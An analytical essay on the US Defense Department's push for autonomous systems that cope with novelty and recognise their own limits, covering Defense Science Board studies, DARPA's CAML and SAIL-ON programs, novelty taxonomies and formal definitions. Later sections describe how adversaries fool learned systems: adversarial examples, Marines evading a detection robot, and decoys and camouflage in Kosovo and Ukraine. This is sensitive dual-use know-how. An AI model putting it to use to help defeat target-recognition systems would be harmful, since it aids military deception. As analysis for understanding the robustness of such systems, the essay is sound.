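# Why the Pentagon wanted AI that can handle surprise and judge its own limits

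## What the Pentagon asked for, and who did the asking

The United States Department of Defense, often called the Pentagon, operates thousands of machines that do part of their work without step-by-step human control. Drones fly themselves between map points, undersea vehicles search for mines, and software watches networks for intruders. From about 2010, the department's scientific advisers and research managers pressed for machines that could keep working when an enemy or the environment did something their designers had not foreseen. They also wanted the machines to detect when a task was beyond their abilities and alert someone.

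The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, set out its demands in two announcements. Launching a program called CAML on 31 January 2019, DARPA (2019) said that autonomous systems could not tell their human partners when a change in weather or lighting made the systems less competent. Two weeks later, launching a program called SAIL-ON, DARPA (2019) said that AI adapted badly to an adversary's surprise actions, changeable weather and unfamiliar terrain.

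A system can meet either demand without the other. Suppose a reconnaissance drone carries software that sorts the vehicles in its camera images into cars, trucks, buses and tanks, and an enemy deploys a missile launcher of a kind absent from the software's training images. A typical classifier computes a score for each of the four types and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. It can't answer "none of these", so it may label the launcher "truck, 0.93". If the drone has orders to stay a kilometre away from every vehicle, the mistake does no harm, because the drone still keeps its distance and finishes the flight. The drone has handled the surprise, but the operator hasn't learned that the label was a guess and so has no warning before the next flight, when the task may be to count launchers.

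The drone could also compare each image with its training images and raise an alarm when the new one resembles none of them. It would then report an unfamiliar object, stop sorting and circle until a person had looked. The report would be correct, but the mission would stall, and if the radio link were down, the drone would keep circling until its fuel ran low. For this sort of reason, the Defense Science Board wrote in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) that it was not sufficient for a machine to be aware of a change; it also had to adapt.

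### Who advises, who pays and who decides

"The Pentagon" here means several bodies with unequal powers. The Defense Science Board (DSB), a committee of outside experts, advises the Secretary of Defense. It cannot commit the department to anything, and both of its studies on autonomy open with a notice that their opinions do not necessarily represent the department's official position. DARPA pays universities and companies for research, but the Army, Navy and Air Force decide what they will buy. Directives bind the whole department, and Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, is the most relevant to the two demands. Test offices check whether systems work. One of them, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), was at least following the research by March 2023, when its *CAML* (2023) profiled DARPA's program. The two demands began as advice and research goals,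 which do not oblige a program manager to buy anything.

In September 2025, President Trump signed an order making "Department of War" a secondary title for the department, which officials may use in correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and non-statutory documents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). The House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 in July 2026 for a defense bill that would write the new name into law. In late October, the title still depended on the order, and the Senate committee's text differed from the House's, as EconoTimes reported in *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law*. "Department of Defense" is the name in statute and in nearly all the documents relevant here.

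### Automation, autonomy and brittleness

Automation follows fixed rules, as when a drone flies to a list of map points in order. Autonomy means delegating a decision or action to a machine within limits that people set. A drone has some autonomy if it is ordered to search a valley and chooses its own route inside a boundary. In 2016 the Defense Science Board drew a sharp line between the two, saying that an autonomous system must be able to compose and choose among courses of action based on its understanding of the world, itself and the situation. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of the service's chief scientist, treated the difference as one of degree and called autonomy "well-designed and highly capable automation". It also adopted a description of autonomous systems as responding to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated.

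Both definitions include what the Pentagon wanted. Under the Air Force's description, a machine that fails at the first surprise isn't autonomous, and the Board's definition includes an understanding of "itself". The DSB's earlier study, from 2012, used a looser definition that counts any capability people delegate to a machine as autonomous, however simple. The looser definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether an autonomous system can handle surprise or judge its own limits.

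Machine learning produces such systems from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect *n* examples, each an input *x* with its correct answer *y*, and a program adjusts the numbers inside a function *f* to make the average error, (1/*n*) Σ error(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), as small as it can. The sum includes only those examples, so training doesn't directly constrain what the function does with the missile launcher. That output depends on the shape the function took while fitting cars, trucks, buses and tanks.

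This is one source of brittleness, meaning good performance in expected conditions followed by sudden failure outside them. Automation was brittle before machine learning, too. The U.S. Air Force wrote in 2015 that most automation to date had worked well in the situations its designers had planned for and needed human help in all the others. But an engineer can read hand-written rules and find the case that the programmer forgot. A learned function has no written record of which conditions it can handle. Training it on more numerous and varied examples widens that range without showing where it ends, which is why the second demand became pressing as the military took up machine learning. DARPA's *CAML* page noted that learned systems could do well in contexts similar to their training but could not communicate how complete that training was for a given task.

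### The two Defense Science Board studies

On 29 March 2010 the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, the official in charge of weapons buying, asked the Board for a task force on autonomy. The instructions leaned towards wider use of autonomy. The task force was to review the technology, find missed opportunities in the services' plans and identify openings for "more aggressive application" of autonomy. It was also to anticipate weaknesses that an adversary could exploit, and to consider whether autonomy might hedge against the failure of military networks. It was then to produce a roadmap for realising autonomy's battlefield potential as rapidly and efficiently as possible.

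The U.S. Air Force had similar ideas. In May 2010, its chief scientist, Werner Dahm, delivered *Technology Horizons*, which called for "certifiable trust in autonomy". Dahm's first argument was that people were the service's largest cost in the area he examined, and that autonomous systems could reduce the need for them. But nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the conditions such systems might meet. He added that adversaries might gain an advantage by fielding them without certification.

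The task force's report, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (July 2012), concluded that the services were making too little use of functions that already worked: automatic take-off and landing, navigation between map points, path planning, and automatic return to base after a loss of communications. In a covering memorandum, the Board's chairman blamed poor design, badly coordinated research and rushed deployment to war zones. The task force's co-chairs added in their own memorandum that operators did not trust a given unmanned system to operate as intended.

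Trust became central in the second study, which the same Under Secretary's office commissioned in November 2014. The office asked the Defense Science Board to identify the scientific, engineering and policy problems limiting the operational use of autonomy. The Board answered in June 2016 that trust was "core" to wider adoption. The department had acquired many unmanned vehicles, but people still operated the vast majority by remote control. The Board urged the department to move faster, partly because rivals could buy the same technology.

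It also gave reasons to doubt that civilian industry would supply everything the military needed. A company can often rearrange a workplace to suit its robots, and it can automate the easy parts of a job and leave the hard parts to people. Outside cyberspace, it rarely faces an intelligent opponent trying to defeat its product. A military force often has to operate in terrain it can't rearrange, may have no one nearby to do the hard parts, and must expect such an opponent.

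Both panels concluded that the Pentagon underused autonomy, but their agreement is weak evidence that a general expansion would have been wise. Both were answering a question that presumed more autonomy was desirable, and both had members from defense contractors, including Lockheed Martin. The narrower 2012 finding, that specific, proven functions were going unused, is easier to accept. So is the task force's finding that many current designs were brittle and that this had held back the benefits the department wanted, since it ran against the general direction of the task force's instructions. The two demands came mostly from people who wanted more autonomous machines and saw surprise and distrust as obstacles.

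### Against "levels of autonomy"

The best-known advice in the 2012 study was to stop ranking systems by "levels of autonomy", scales that run from full human control to full machine control. Many of these scales derive from work that the engineer Thomas Sheridan did for NASA. Sheridan meant his scale to describe what the human and the machine are each doing at a given moment in a mission, but the military services had turned it into a series of development milestones.

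The Defense Science Board's task force objected that a mission involves many functions running at once, each dividing the work differently between person and computer, so one aircraft can be at several levels of autonomy at the same time. The division also changes between take-off, search and landing. Ranking systems by level focuses engineers on the machine's functions rather than on the joint work of machine and operator, and the task force blamed this approach for designs that left gaps when unforeseen conditions arose. It proposed that designers instead consider which decisions they were delegating, at which rank of command and in which phase of the mission, and what they were giving up in return.

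Three years after that advice, the U.S. Air Force was still listing levels, from "fully manual" to "full autonomy", but it applied them to single functions and allowed them to change over time, which meets much of the objection. Its example of full autonomy was a system on the F-16 fighter that detects an impending crash into the ground, takes control at the last possible instant, recovers the aircraft and hands control back. This example illustrates the task force's point, since it would be absurd to call the F-16 itself "fully autonomous" when the system has complete control of only one function for a few seconds.

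### The price of an optimal design

The Defense Science Board put the trade-off between optimality and resilience first among the drawbacks that designers should weigh. An optimal algorithm gives the most precise or efficient result, but only in situations that its designers understand well or have modelled completely. Optimizing for those situations can make a system brittle in others. The task force also noticed that once a system has more capacity, commanders plan missions that use all of it, leaving no spare capacity to absorb a surprise.

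Suppose design A, optimised for expected conditions, scores 100 in them and 20 in unexpected ones, while design B scores 90 and 70. If unexpected conditions occur with probability *p*, A averages 100 − 80*p* and B averages 90 − 20*p*, so A has the higher average as long as *p* is below one in six. The optimised design is therefore a reasonable choice in a predictable setting, and the decision depends on the estimate of *p*. The department's experience was a poor guide to *p* because most of it, the co-chairs wrote, came from benign threat environments in which nobody challenged American control of the air. In war, *p* can also change, because an enemy who learns where design A is weak has good reason to create the conditions it handles badly.

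The task force's own example is less persuasive than the principle, because it shows an organisation pushed past its designed capacity rather than an algorithm failing because it was tuned too finely. Planners had expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air for reconnaissance, but demand grew to 85, around the clock, and a single combat air patrol could need 170 people to support it. The task force also asked for a formal measure of brittleness. Without one, a buyer comparing A with B has figures for the 100 and the 90 but can do little more than guess at the 20 and the 70.

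### Milestones

- March 2010: The Under Secretary for acquisition commissions the Defense Science Board's first study of autonomy.
- May 2010: The U.S. Air Force's chief scientist calls for "certifiable trust in autonomy".
- July 2012: The Defense Science Board finds autonomy underused and advises dropping "levels of autonomy".
- November 2012: The department issues Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which it revises in January 2023.
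- June 2016: The Defense Science Board calls trust "core" to wider adoption.
- January and February 2019: DARPA announces CAML, on self-assessment, and then SAIL-ON, on novelty.
- September 2025: "Department of War" becomes the department's secondary title.
- July 2026: The House votes to put that title into law; in late October it still rests on the president's order.

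## Novelty: when the world breaks a system's assumptions

In March 2019 DARPA followed its SAIL-ON announcement with a formal call for research proposals. The call defined "novelty" because teams working on board games, image recognition and military planning would all need to use the word in the same way. DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) defines novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, whether a program, a person or another machine.

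An explicit assumption is one somebody wrote down, such as a line in a route planner that gives enemy missiles a maximum range of 50 km. An implicit assumption follows from how engineers built the system, and perhaps nobody ever stated it. The missile launcher that the drone's software labelled a truck violated the implicit assumption that only four types of vehicle exist, which was not written anywhere in the code.

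Because systems differ in their assumptions, an event can be novel to one and routine to another. The launcher is not novel to a classifier trained on pictures of launchers. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) write in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* that nothing is novel in itself, only in comparison with something else. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) give the civilian example of self-checkout machines, which spread through supermarkets after the early 2000s and were novel to shoppers who had only ever paid a cashier.

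The call isn't entirely clear about whose assumptions count. One passage refers to assumptions about "the world", meaning a specified domain such as chess, while another refers to assumptions in an agent's model of the world. If an experimenter adds a rule to chess, the domain changes for every player, but a program that already allowed for the rule has nothing to adapt to. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, objected to defining novelty by the agent's experience, because two agents then face the "same" novelty only if they have identical histories. They defined it as a difference between two environments, regardless of which agent is in them. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, also defined it by the environment, as a sudden change in its mechanics or properties. This kind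 of definition suits an experimenter who wants to give every contestant the same test. But the agent-relative definition is the right one for a commander, who needs to know whether a particular machine will meet something it can't handle.

### The case against earlier AI

According to DARPA, past approaches to AI had not succeeded at handling novelty. Expert systems, which apply rules that engineers collect from human specialists, failed because they were brittle and because people had to keep paying to update the rules as the world changed. Researchers devised case-based reasoning to adapt old solutions to new problems, but in practice the programs retrieved a similar case and used its solution unaltered. Transfer learning applies knowledge from one task to another, but engineers have to do that work carefully before deployment, so it doesn't help with surprises during a mission.

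Game-playing programs had beaten the best human players, but DARPA argued that AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and Libratus, which plays poker, generated huge amounts of practice in games whose inputs, outputs and rules never changed. Self-driving cars could handle new situations only after retraining on many miles of driving that included those situations.

In most of these examples, people do the adapting, or it happens before the machine is put to use. This seems a fair description of the field in 2019. "Failed" is too strong for the game-playing programs, though, because their designers never tried to make them handle a change of rules. DARPA's better complaint was that the people who built a system usually also invented the surprises used to test it.

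Models now learn from far more varied data. *Open-World Vision*, a workshop description from the computer-vision conference CVPR, presents pretraining on web data as a shift towards an open-world approach. Fewer things will be novel to a model trained this way, but a weapon that an enemy has kept secret still would be, because the web has no photographs of it.

### Eight types, in chess and in war

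DARPA's call included a first attempt at a hierarchy of novelty types, with a warning that levels might be missing, redundant or in the wrong order. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe three early categories: a new class of thing, a changed attribute of a familiar thing, and a changed representation, such as a video game screen turned upside down. A working group of the program's researchers then drew up eight types, and new classes, attributes or representations can occur within each. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, published the final list with a chess example for each type.

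Chadwick and colleagues, a group from two Navy laboratories and a contractor, had meanwhile worked out military examples. In their "Scenario Zero", a simulated mission, an AI agent flies a fighter jet to destroy an enemy ammunition store while avoiding two surface-to-air missile launchers. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles' range stays constant. When the range increases, the missiles shoot the jet down, and because the agent cannot detect the change, it keeps sending aircraft that are shot down in the same way.

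| Type | What is new | Chess example (Holder and colleagues) | Scenario Zero example (Chadwick and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A thing without goals | The board has more columns | A civilian town or embassy lies near the target |
| Agents | Someone or something with goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy | The launchers' missiles fly further |
| Actions | Another agent's behaviour | The opponent takes longer over each move | A launcher becomes mobile |
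| Relations | A fixed relationship between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares | A launcher stands closer to a no-fire site |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | A capture also removes the capturing side's piece | A sensor feeds the jet false data |
| Environment | A feature of the whole setting | Every third turn, all pieces move forward one square | Every order to fire takes effect after a delay |
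| Goals | What another agent is trying to do | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type | A launcher's crew stops defending the store and hunts the jet |
| Events | A change that no agent brings about | Captured pieces return after a delay | An enemy fighter appears in mid-mission |

Chadwick and colleagues called the sixth type of novelty "rules", meaning constraints on everyone in the scene, but the January 2022 list that Molineaux and colleagues reproduce already uses "environments". The newer name better fits changes in weather and gravity. Gamage and colleagues, for example, reversed gravity in their version of the video game Angry Birds.

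The working group meant the types to be mutually exclusive, but the examples overlap. A launcher that starts to move is a novelty of action, but Chadwick and colleagues list one that moves towards the jet under interactions. A sensor that goes silent counts as a changed relation, while one that transmits false data counts as a changed interaction. The enemy fighter is listed as an event, although events are not supposed to be deliberate acts and somebody presumably sent the fighter. Chadwick and colleagues acknowledged that some novelties fit more than one type, and that Scenario Zero was too simple to yield many good examples of the last three types.

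Molineaux and colleagues reported that the definitions were loose enough that different groups applied different standards, and they wrote a logical test for each type. To count as an object novelty, a change must add a new type of object, give objects a new property or alter how such a property is distributed at the start. It must also affect how the environment works. Adding one more truck of a familiar kind doesn't qualify. They also noted that the word "hierarchy" is still used for historical reasons, even though no type ranks above another.

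Chadwick and colleagues wanted to vary the difficulty of a novelty as well as its type. For missile range, they proposed random draws from normal distributions averaging 50 km in the easy version, 55 km in the medium and 60 km in the hard, with standard deviations of 2, 2.5 and 3 km. If the agent's planner assumes a maximum of 50 km, the figure they use in another example, half of the easy draws fall within that limit and so aren't novel to it. They also set aside novelties that would make the mission easier. The mapping shows that military examples exist for every type, but it is much weaker evidence that the types cover the novelties a war produces, because people came up with the examples by working from the list of types.

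### Noise, rare events and other neighbours

*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) discusses planning software for an underwater vehicle whose developers had worked in a simulator where every change in a sensor reading meant a real change in the vehicle's situation. In the open sea, readings also vary at random, which is called noise. Such software tends to report this noise as a constant series of discrepancies, and it can get stuck replanning while the vehicle freezes or drifts off course. Noise was novel to this system, even though no single reading was, because it violated an assumption built into the software. It stopped being novel once the developers grouped nearby readings and treated them as equivalent.

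A rare event can still be expected. A double six comes up once in 36 throws, and any program that models two fair dice already allows for it. A third die would be novel to that program even if the total were seven. Traffic accidents are harder to classify. Gamage and colleagues call them generally novel for self-driving cars, because few appear in the training data and each tends to look different. A designer might reply that the car's software already has a category for collisions. Both can be right, because an accident can fit the software's assumption that collisions sometimes happen but violate its assumption that road scenes resemble the training images. Violating the second assumption causes trouble for a camera system that learned from examples.

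Anomalies are data that depart from the usual pattern. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) consider a transmission glitch that corrupts the picture of a static scene the system has viewed before. They call this "faux novelty" because the data are anomalous but nothing in the scene has changed. The glitch might still count as novelty under DARPA's wording if the designers had assumed a clean link. It is more dangerous when something new produces familiar data, as when a decoy launcher is new to the jet's software but produces the same data as a real one. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of recognition systems, similarly notes that unknown inputs need not look uncertain to the system. An alarm that responds only to odd data or low confidence will therefore miss some novelties.

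An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. When an attacker doctors a photograph of an ordinary truck, the truck is still ordinary, but the assumption that tiny changes to an image don't matter no longer holds. Holder and colleagues give "cyclic" attacks in Go as an example of novel adversarial behaviour. These attacks are a style of play that exploits a weakness in strong Go programs. Every move is legal and the program has the rules right, but it learned to play against opponents who didn't play that way. DARPA's definition of novelty covers assumptions about other agents, so it includes these attacks, which give some retrospective support to DARPA's doubts about game-playing AI.

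That leaves distributional shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Suppose someone swaps a fair die for one that shows a six a third of the time. This changes the frequencies without adding an object or rule. Boult and colleagues count such a change as novelty if the description of the world includes probabilities. Kejriwal and Thomas distinguish "structural" from "distributional" novelty and regard the structural kind as central to game-playing agents, which get few observations and have to react quickly. The two kinds differ in how much evidence is needed to detect them. If someone adds a third die, one throw reveals it, but an observer choosing between "fair" and "a third sixes" needs about 36 throws, on average, to reach odds of twenty to one.

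### A formal account

Boult and colleagues, several of them from teams in the program, set out to replace this vocabulary with mathematics. Let *w* be a state of the world and *P*(*w*) what the sensors deliver of it. Let *E* be the set of states the agent has experienced. A function *D*(*w*, *w*′) measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and a threshold *δ* sets the largest difference that still counts as "the same". A new state *w*′ is a world novelty if

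min *D*(*w*, *w*′) > *δ*, taking the minimum over all *w* in *E*.

A world novelty lies further than a threshold *δ* from everything the agent has encountered. An observation novelty is defined in a similar way, but the distance is measured in sensor data. An agent novelty is an input that the agent's own software either labels as new or can't match to a known state. The framework also includes regret, the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best available action, to measure how much is at stake.

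Suppose a jet has met launchers with ranges of 48 and 50 km, *D* is the difference in range, and *δ* is 2 km. A launcher with a 60 km range is a world novelty because its range differs from the nearest precedent by 10 km, which is more than *δ*. If the sensors report only a launcher's position and model, and neither has changed, the observation is the same as before. Boult and colleagues call this an imperceptible novelty. It is also an ignored novelty, because the software raises no alarm. The planner keeps the jet 55 km away as usual, and the jet is lost. If a lost jet scores 1 and a safe return scores 0, the regret is 1, because a route 65 km away would have been safe.

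Suppose the new range is 51 km instead. This counts as a novelty if *δ* is half a kilometre, but not if it is 2 km. Even when it counts, the 55 km route remains safe and the regret is zero, so it is a "managed" novelty. Chadwick and colleagues suggest calling a 51 km missile a nuisance novelty, but Boult and colleagues use that term for a novelty where regret calculated from the whole world differs from regret calculated from the observations. By their definition, the 60 km launcher is the nuisance novelty, because even the best possible agent with those sensors would have had no reason to fly wider.

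The arithmetic depends on which functions and thresholds people choose, and Boult and colleagues write that any task has infinitely many theories of novelty, one for each choice. They also define novelty relative to a system's experience, while DARPA defined it relative to the system's assumptions, and the two can differ. If an engineer has told the planner to allow for ranges of up to 100 km, the 60 km launcher violates no assumption about range, however much it differs from anything the jet has met. The two definitions are closer for a system that learns from examples, since most of its assumptions come from its experience.

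Boult and colleagues tried the framework on CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program keeps a hinged pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. The program receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation of the pole, but not the strength of gravity, the length of the pole or the force of its own pushes. They gave a near-optimal program wrong values for these hidden quantities and didn't let it adapt. Its predictions got worse as the assumed pushing force moved away from the true one, but it balanced the pole just as well over a wide range of gravity and pushing force. So a novelty can be large, by a sensible measure of difference, without hurting performance. A steady sideways force that the program had not allowed for did make it perform worse.

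### Is the definition too broad to measure?

Implicit assumptions are unwritten, and nobody can count them. After almost any failure, an engineer can name an assumption that broke, so the definition may fit every failure without predicting any. Kejriwal and Thomas, who built a Monopoly simulator to test the program's agents, thought the definition was good but noted that it covers a very broad range of novelties.

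DARPA limited the scope of novelty by tying "the world" to a specified domain. In Monopoly, for example, someone can list the dice, colours and rents and then change one. Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, warns that a partially open world of this kind risks shifting attention to skills specific to the problem. The military has a further difficulty because a battlefield has no rulebook from which to make such a list.

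Researchers have also measured a novelty's consequences instead of the assumptions it breaks. A Monopoly player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. Recolouring Boardwalk alone changes the game substantially, because its owner can then build without buying Park Place, while recolouring both changes almost nothing. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) counts a proposed novelty as viable only if it shifts a baseline program's win rate far enough, up or down. Each experiment uses three tournaments of 10,000 games. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* similarly starts from sudden, unannounced changes that degrade performance. The agent must find when the change came and what revised expertise would restore acceptable results. This approach doesn't require anyone to list assumptions, but the score depends on the baseline as well as the novelty.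 The simplest program in Kejriwal and Thomas's simulator never builds houses, so it can't use the new freedom to build on Boardwalk.

Molineaux and colleagues avoid the baseline by defining novelty as a set of edits to a written description of an environment, which a computer can generate without limit. Boult and colleagues had argued that any such scheme must be incomplete, because the worlds and edits it can produce themselves form a closed world. This incompleteness is tolerable in a laboratory, where a fair comparison needs only a good supply of changes, but it matters a great deal to anyone using laboratory results to predict how a machine will do in a war.

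DARPA had hoped for quantitative measures of how difficult a novelty would be for an AI system. Two years after the program ended, Holder and colleagues, including the program's manager, Ted Senator, concluded that difficulty depended heavily on the agent and that there was still no clear way to measure it in advance. Scheirer (2024), in *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, asked whether a hierarchy of novelty had any theoretical basis. The definition can be used to judge whether a particular change broke a particular system's assumptions and how much that hurt its performance, but it doesn't give a buyer a figure for how much surprise a machine can handle.

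## Surprise and deception created by an enemy

According to the Defense Science Board, military work differs from most commercial work because it involves unprepared terrain, a lack of people nearby to do the hard parts, and an intelligent opponent. Each of these conditions makes the others worse. If a warehouse robot misreads shiny boxes, the manager can ban them or have a person carry them. A commander can do neither in territory the enemy controls, and an enemy who learns of the problem will deliberately put more shiny boxes in the robot's way.

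Some companies do face such opponents, in cyberspace and probably in share trading too. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes, and five years later US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, discussed the crash in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study of weapons that choose their own targets. He thought "behavioral hacking" might have contributed, meaning that someone exploited the predictable behaviour of trading programs without breaking into them. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre pointed out that nobody can impose such a pause in war.

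The argument from an adaptive adversary, an opponent who studies a system and changes behaviour to defeat it, runs as follows:

1. War rewards surprise, so an enemy has good reason to spend effort on it.
2. An enemy can watch, probe or capture a fielded system and learn how it behaves.
3. A system that learned from examples has gaps that its makers don't know about.
4. Therefore an enemy will find some of those gaps and create the conditions in which the system fails.

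The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third follows because training constrains a learned function only where there are examples. The Defense Science Board made a similar point about autonomous systems in general, saying that their software creates many more points of attack and that developers will not find them all before deployment.

But the conclusion also depends on the enemy being able to create the bad conditions before the system's owners fix the weakness, and with little enough effort and risk to make it worthwhile. Most of the disagreement is about whether an enemy can do this.

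### Chance and choice

Suppose a system identifies vehicles correctly 99% of the time when they have ordinary paint and 60% of the time when they have an odd pattern. If 5% of vehicles have the odd pattern by chance, the system's average accuracy is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 60, or about 97%. If an enemy paints the pattern on every vehicle, accuracy falls to 60%, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

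If a share *q* of the vehicles have the odd pattern, accuracy is 99 − 39*q* per cent. Peacetime records may be a poor guide to *q* because the enemy partly decides it in war. The same problem arises in choosing between an optimised design and a resilient one.

B's rarity is also less reassuring than it seems, because if B occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen cases has about a 90% chance of missing it. A real system may have hundreds of such weak spots. Random encounters are spread across all of them, so average performance hardly changes, but an enemy who finds a few can exploit the worst of them.

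The 60% figure assumes the extreme case of an enemy with complete control over conditions. In practice, the enemy also has to pay for the paint. In this example, the pattern raises a vehicle's chance of escaping recognition from 1% to 40%. If recognition means certain destruction and the vehicle is worth $1 million, its owner should be willing to pay up to $390,000 for a pattern that works in one encounter. An enemy will therefore put a cheap disguise on everything and save an expensive one for whatever matters most.

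### The Marines and the detection robot

The best-known story about a trained AI system facing inventive opponents comes from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), which relies on the recollections of Phil Root, a DARPA official. The system was part of Squad X, a program that aimed to give infantry units AI "as a true partner" (DARPA, *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace*, 2019). Engineers wanted the system to detect people approaching a squad in a town.

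A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to supply it with data, and on the seventh day they tried to beat it, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Any Marine who touched the robot undetected would win. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Root remembered hearing them giggle the whole way. Another held a fir tree in front of him as he walked. All eight reached the robot undetected.

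The Marines had supplied the software's examples of what a person looks like, so they knew it had learned to recognise people walking. To avoid detection, they stopped walking. They did not attack the software or even need to see it. An enemy patrol would not know what examples the software had learned from, though it might learn much the same by watching which approaches set off an alarm.

The story is weak evidence, an official's memory of one day's game retold in a book. If the eight attempts had been independent, a system with a 31% chance of detecting each Marine would still have missed all eight about one time in twenty, and the attempts weren't independent, since four of the Marines went in pairs. The story also offers no comparison with a human sentry, who would presumably have noticed Marines giggling inside a box. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what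 AI could do in 2023, and vision software has improved greatly since then. A current system might well recognise a somersaulting Marine. The story does illustrate how little effort it can take to find a gap in a system trained on a narrow range of behaviour.

### Counting tanks in Kosovo

Decoys are much older than machine learning, and the most often cited case is the war over Kosovo. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed Serbian forces for 78 days to try to stop their attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. Afterwards, The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* described how fake guns and painted roads had fooled NATO. Its reporter saw hardly any wrecked military vehicles on a 400-mile tour of heavily bombed areas.

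NATO's own figures fell too. *Disjointed War*, a study by the research organisation RAND, compares three counts: one the US Joint Chiefs of Staff presented as the bombing ended, one from a NATO review three months later, and one *Newsweek* published the following year.

| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
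| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. The Joint Chiefs did not specify on their slide whether the vehicles had been destroyed, damaged or merely attacked. The NATO review counted a strike as successful if at least two kinds of evidence supported it, such as a pilot's report and a cockpit video. *Newsweek* relied on a working draft by part of a NATO team studying the effects of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*. According to a British minister's answer recorded by UK Parliament (2000), the NATO review's 93 vehicles included 26 wrecks that investigators had found on the ground: 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. *Newsweek*'s 14 could well be the same tanks.

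The serious dispute is therefore about the other 67. NATO's investigators said that Serbian forces had removed damaged vehicles, but the weapons-effects team found no drag marks, and *Disjointed War* doubts that troops under air attack would have risked moving useless wrecks. Yugoslavia's own arms-control declarations show a fall of only nine tanks over the period, from 1,025 to 1,016, though its government had reasons to distort the figure. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) gives some support to NATO's account. Haun describes returning to Kosovo in 2010 to check six of the strikes he had flown as an A-10 pilot, and villagers at one site told him that either Serbian or NATO-led troops had towed damaged vehicles away.

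Decoys explain less of the low toll on Serbian tanks and guns than popular accounts suggest. The NATO review examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* breaks them down into five groups: 26 wrecks, 67 hits supported by other evidence, 19 duplicate reports, 60 strikes that investigators couldn't confirm and 9 decoys. Decoys were therefore 5% of the total, and would have been 38% even if every unconfirmed strike had hit one. *Disjointed War* gives other reasons for the low toll. Clouds covered at least half the sky 72% of the time, pilots stayed high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and Serbian troops could leave their tanks hidden because they faced no NATO ground invasion.

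The Kosovo war is good evidence that an enemy will adapt. Haun recalls that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days, and that decoys multiplied as the war went on. The war offers little evidence about machine-learning systems, because the decoys fooled mostly human observers.

### Decoys in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a closer test because some drones there use software to recognise targets. Russian forces have put zebra-like camouflage on some of their equipment. Chapple's *Камуфляж «зебри»* ("Zebra camouflage") quotes the reasoning that a drone will be less effective if a pattern is missing from its database. This is the same problem as the unfamiliar missile launcher, but here the enemy has deliberately made a familiar vehicle look unfamiliar.

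Most of the other tricks would also work on a person. In November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* reported fake air-defence positions with mannequins along roads in occupied territory. Miller (2026), in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*, noted that AI could mistake such a mannequin for a soldier and waste ammunition on it. According to Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, China was supplying Russia with growing numbers of inflatable military vehicles to attract Ukrainian drones. In early December, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy launchers that Russian troops had left in plain view near much better hidden real ones.

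Placing the dummy near the real launcher is clever because an observer who has found one launcher may reasonably assume there isn't another and stop looking. Software that reports the most visible match in each image could make the same mistake, and would do so with high confidence.

Ukrainian forces also use deception. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, writes that his first task at a command post in Pokrovsk in January 2025 was to make a fake radio call, because he knew Russian forces were listening.

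Armies keep buying and building decoys, which suggests that they find them worthwhile and supports the premise about cost. This doesn't show how often a drone's software mistakes a decoy for a real target, or whether a human pilot watching the same video would do better. Both armies have reasons to keep those figures secret.

### Attacks designed against learned systems

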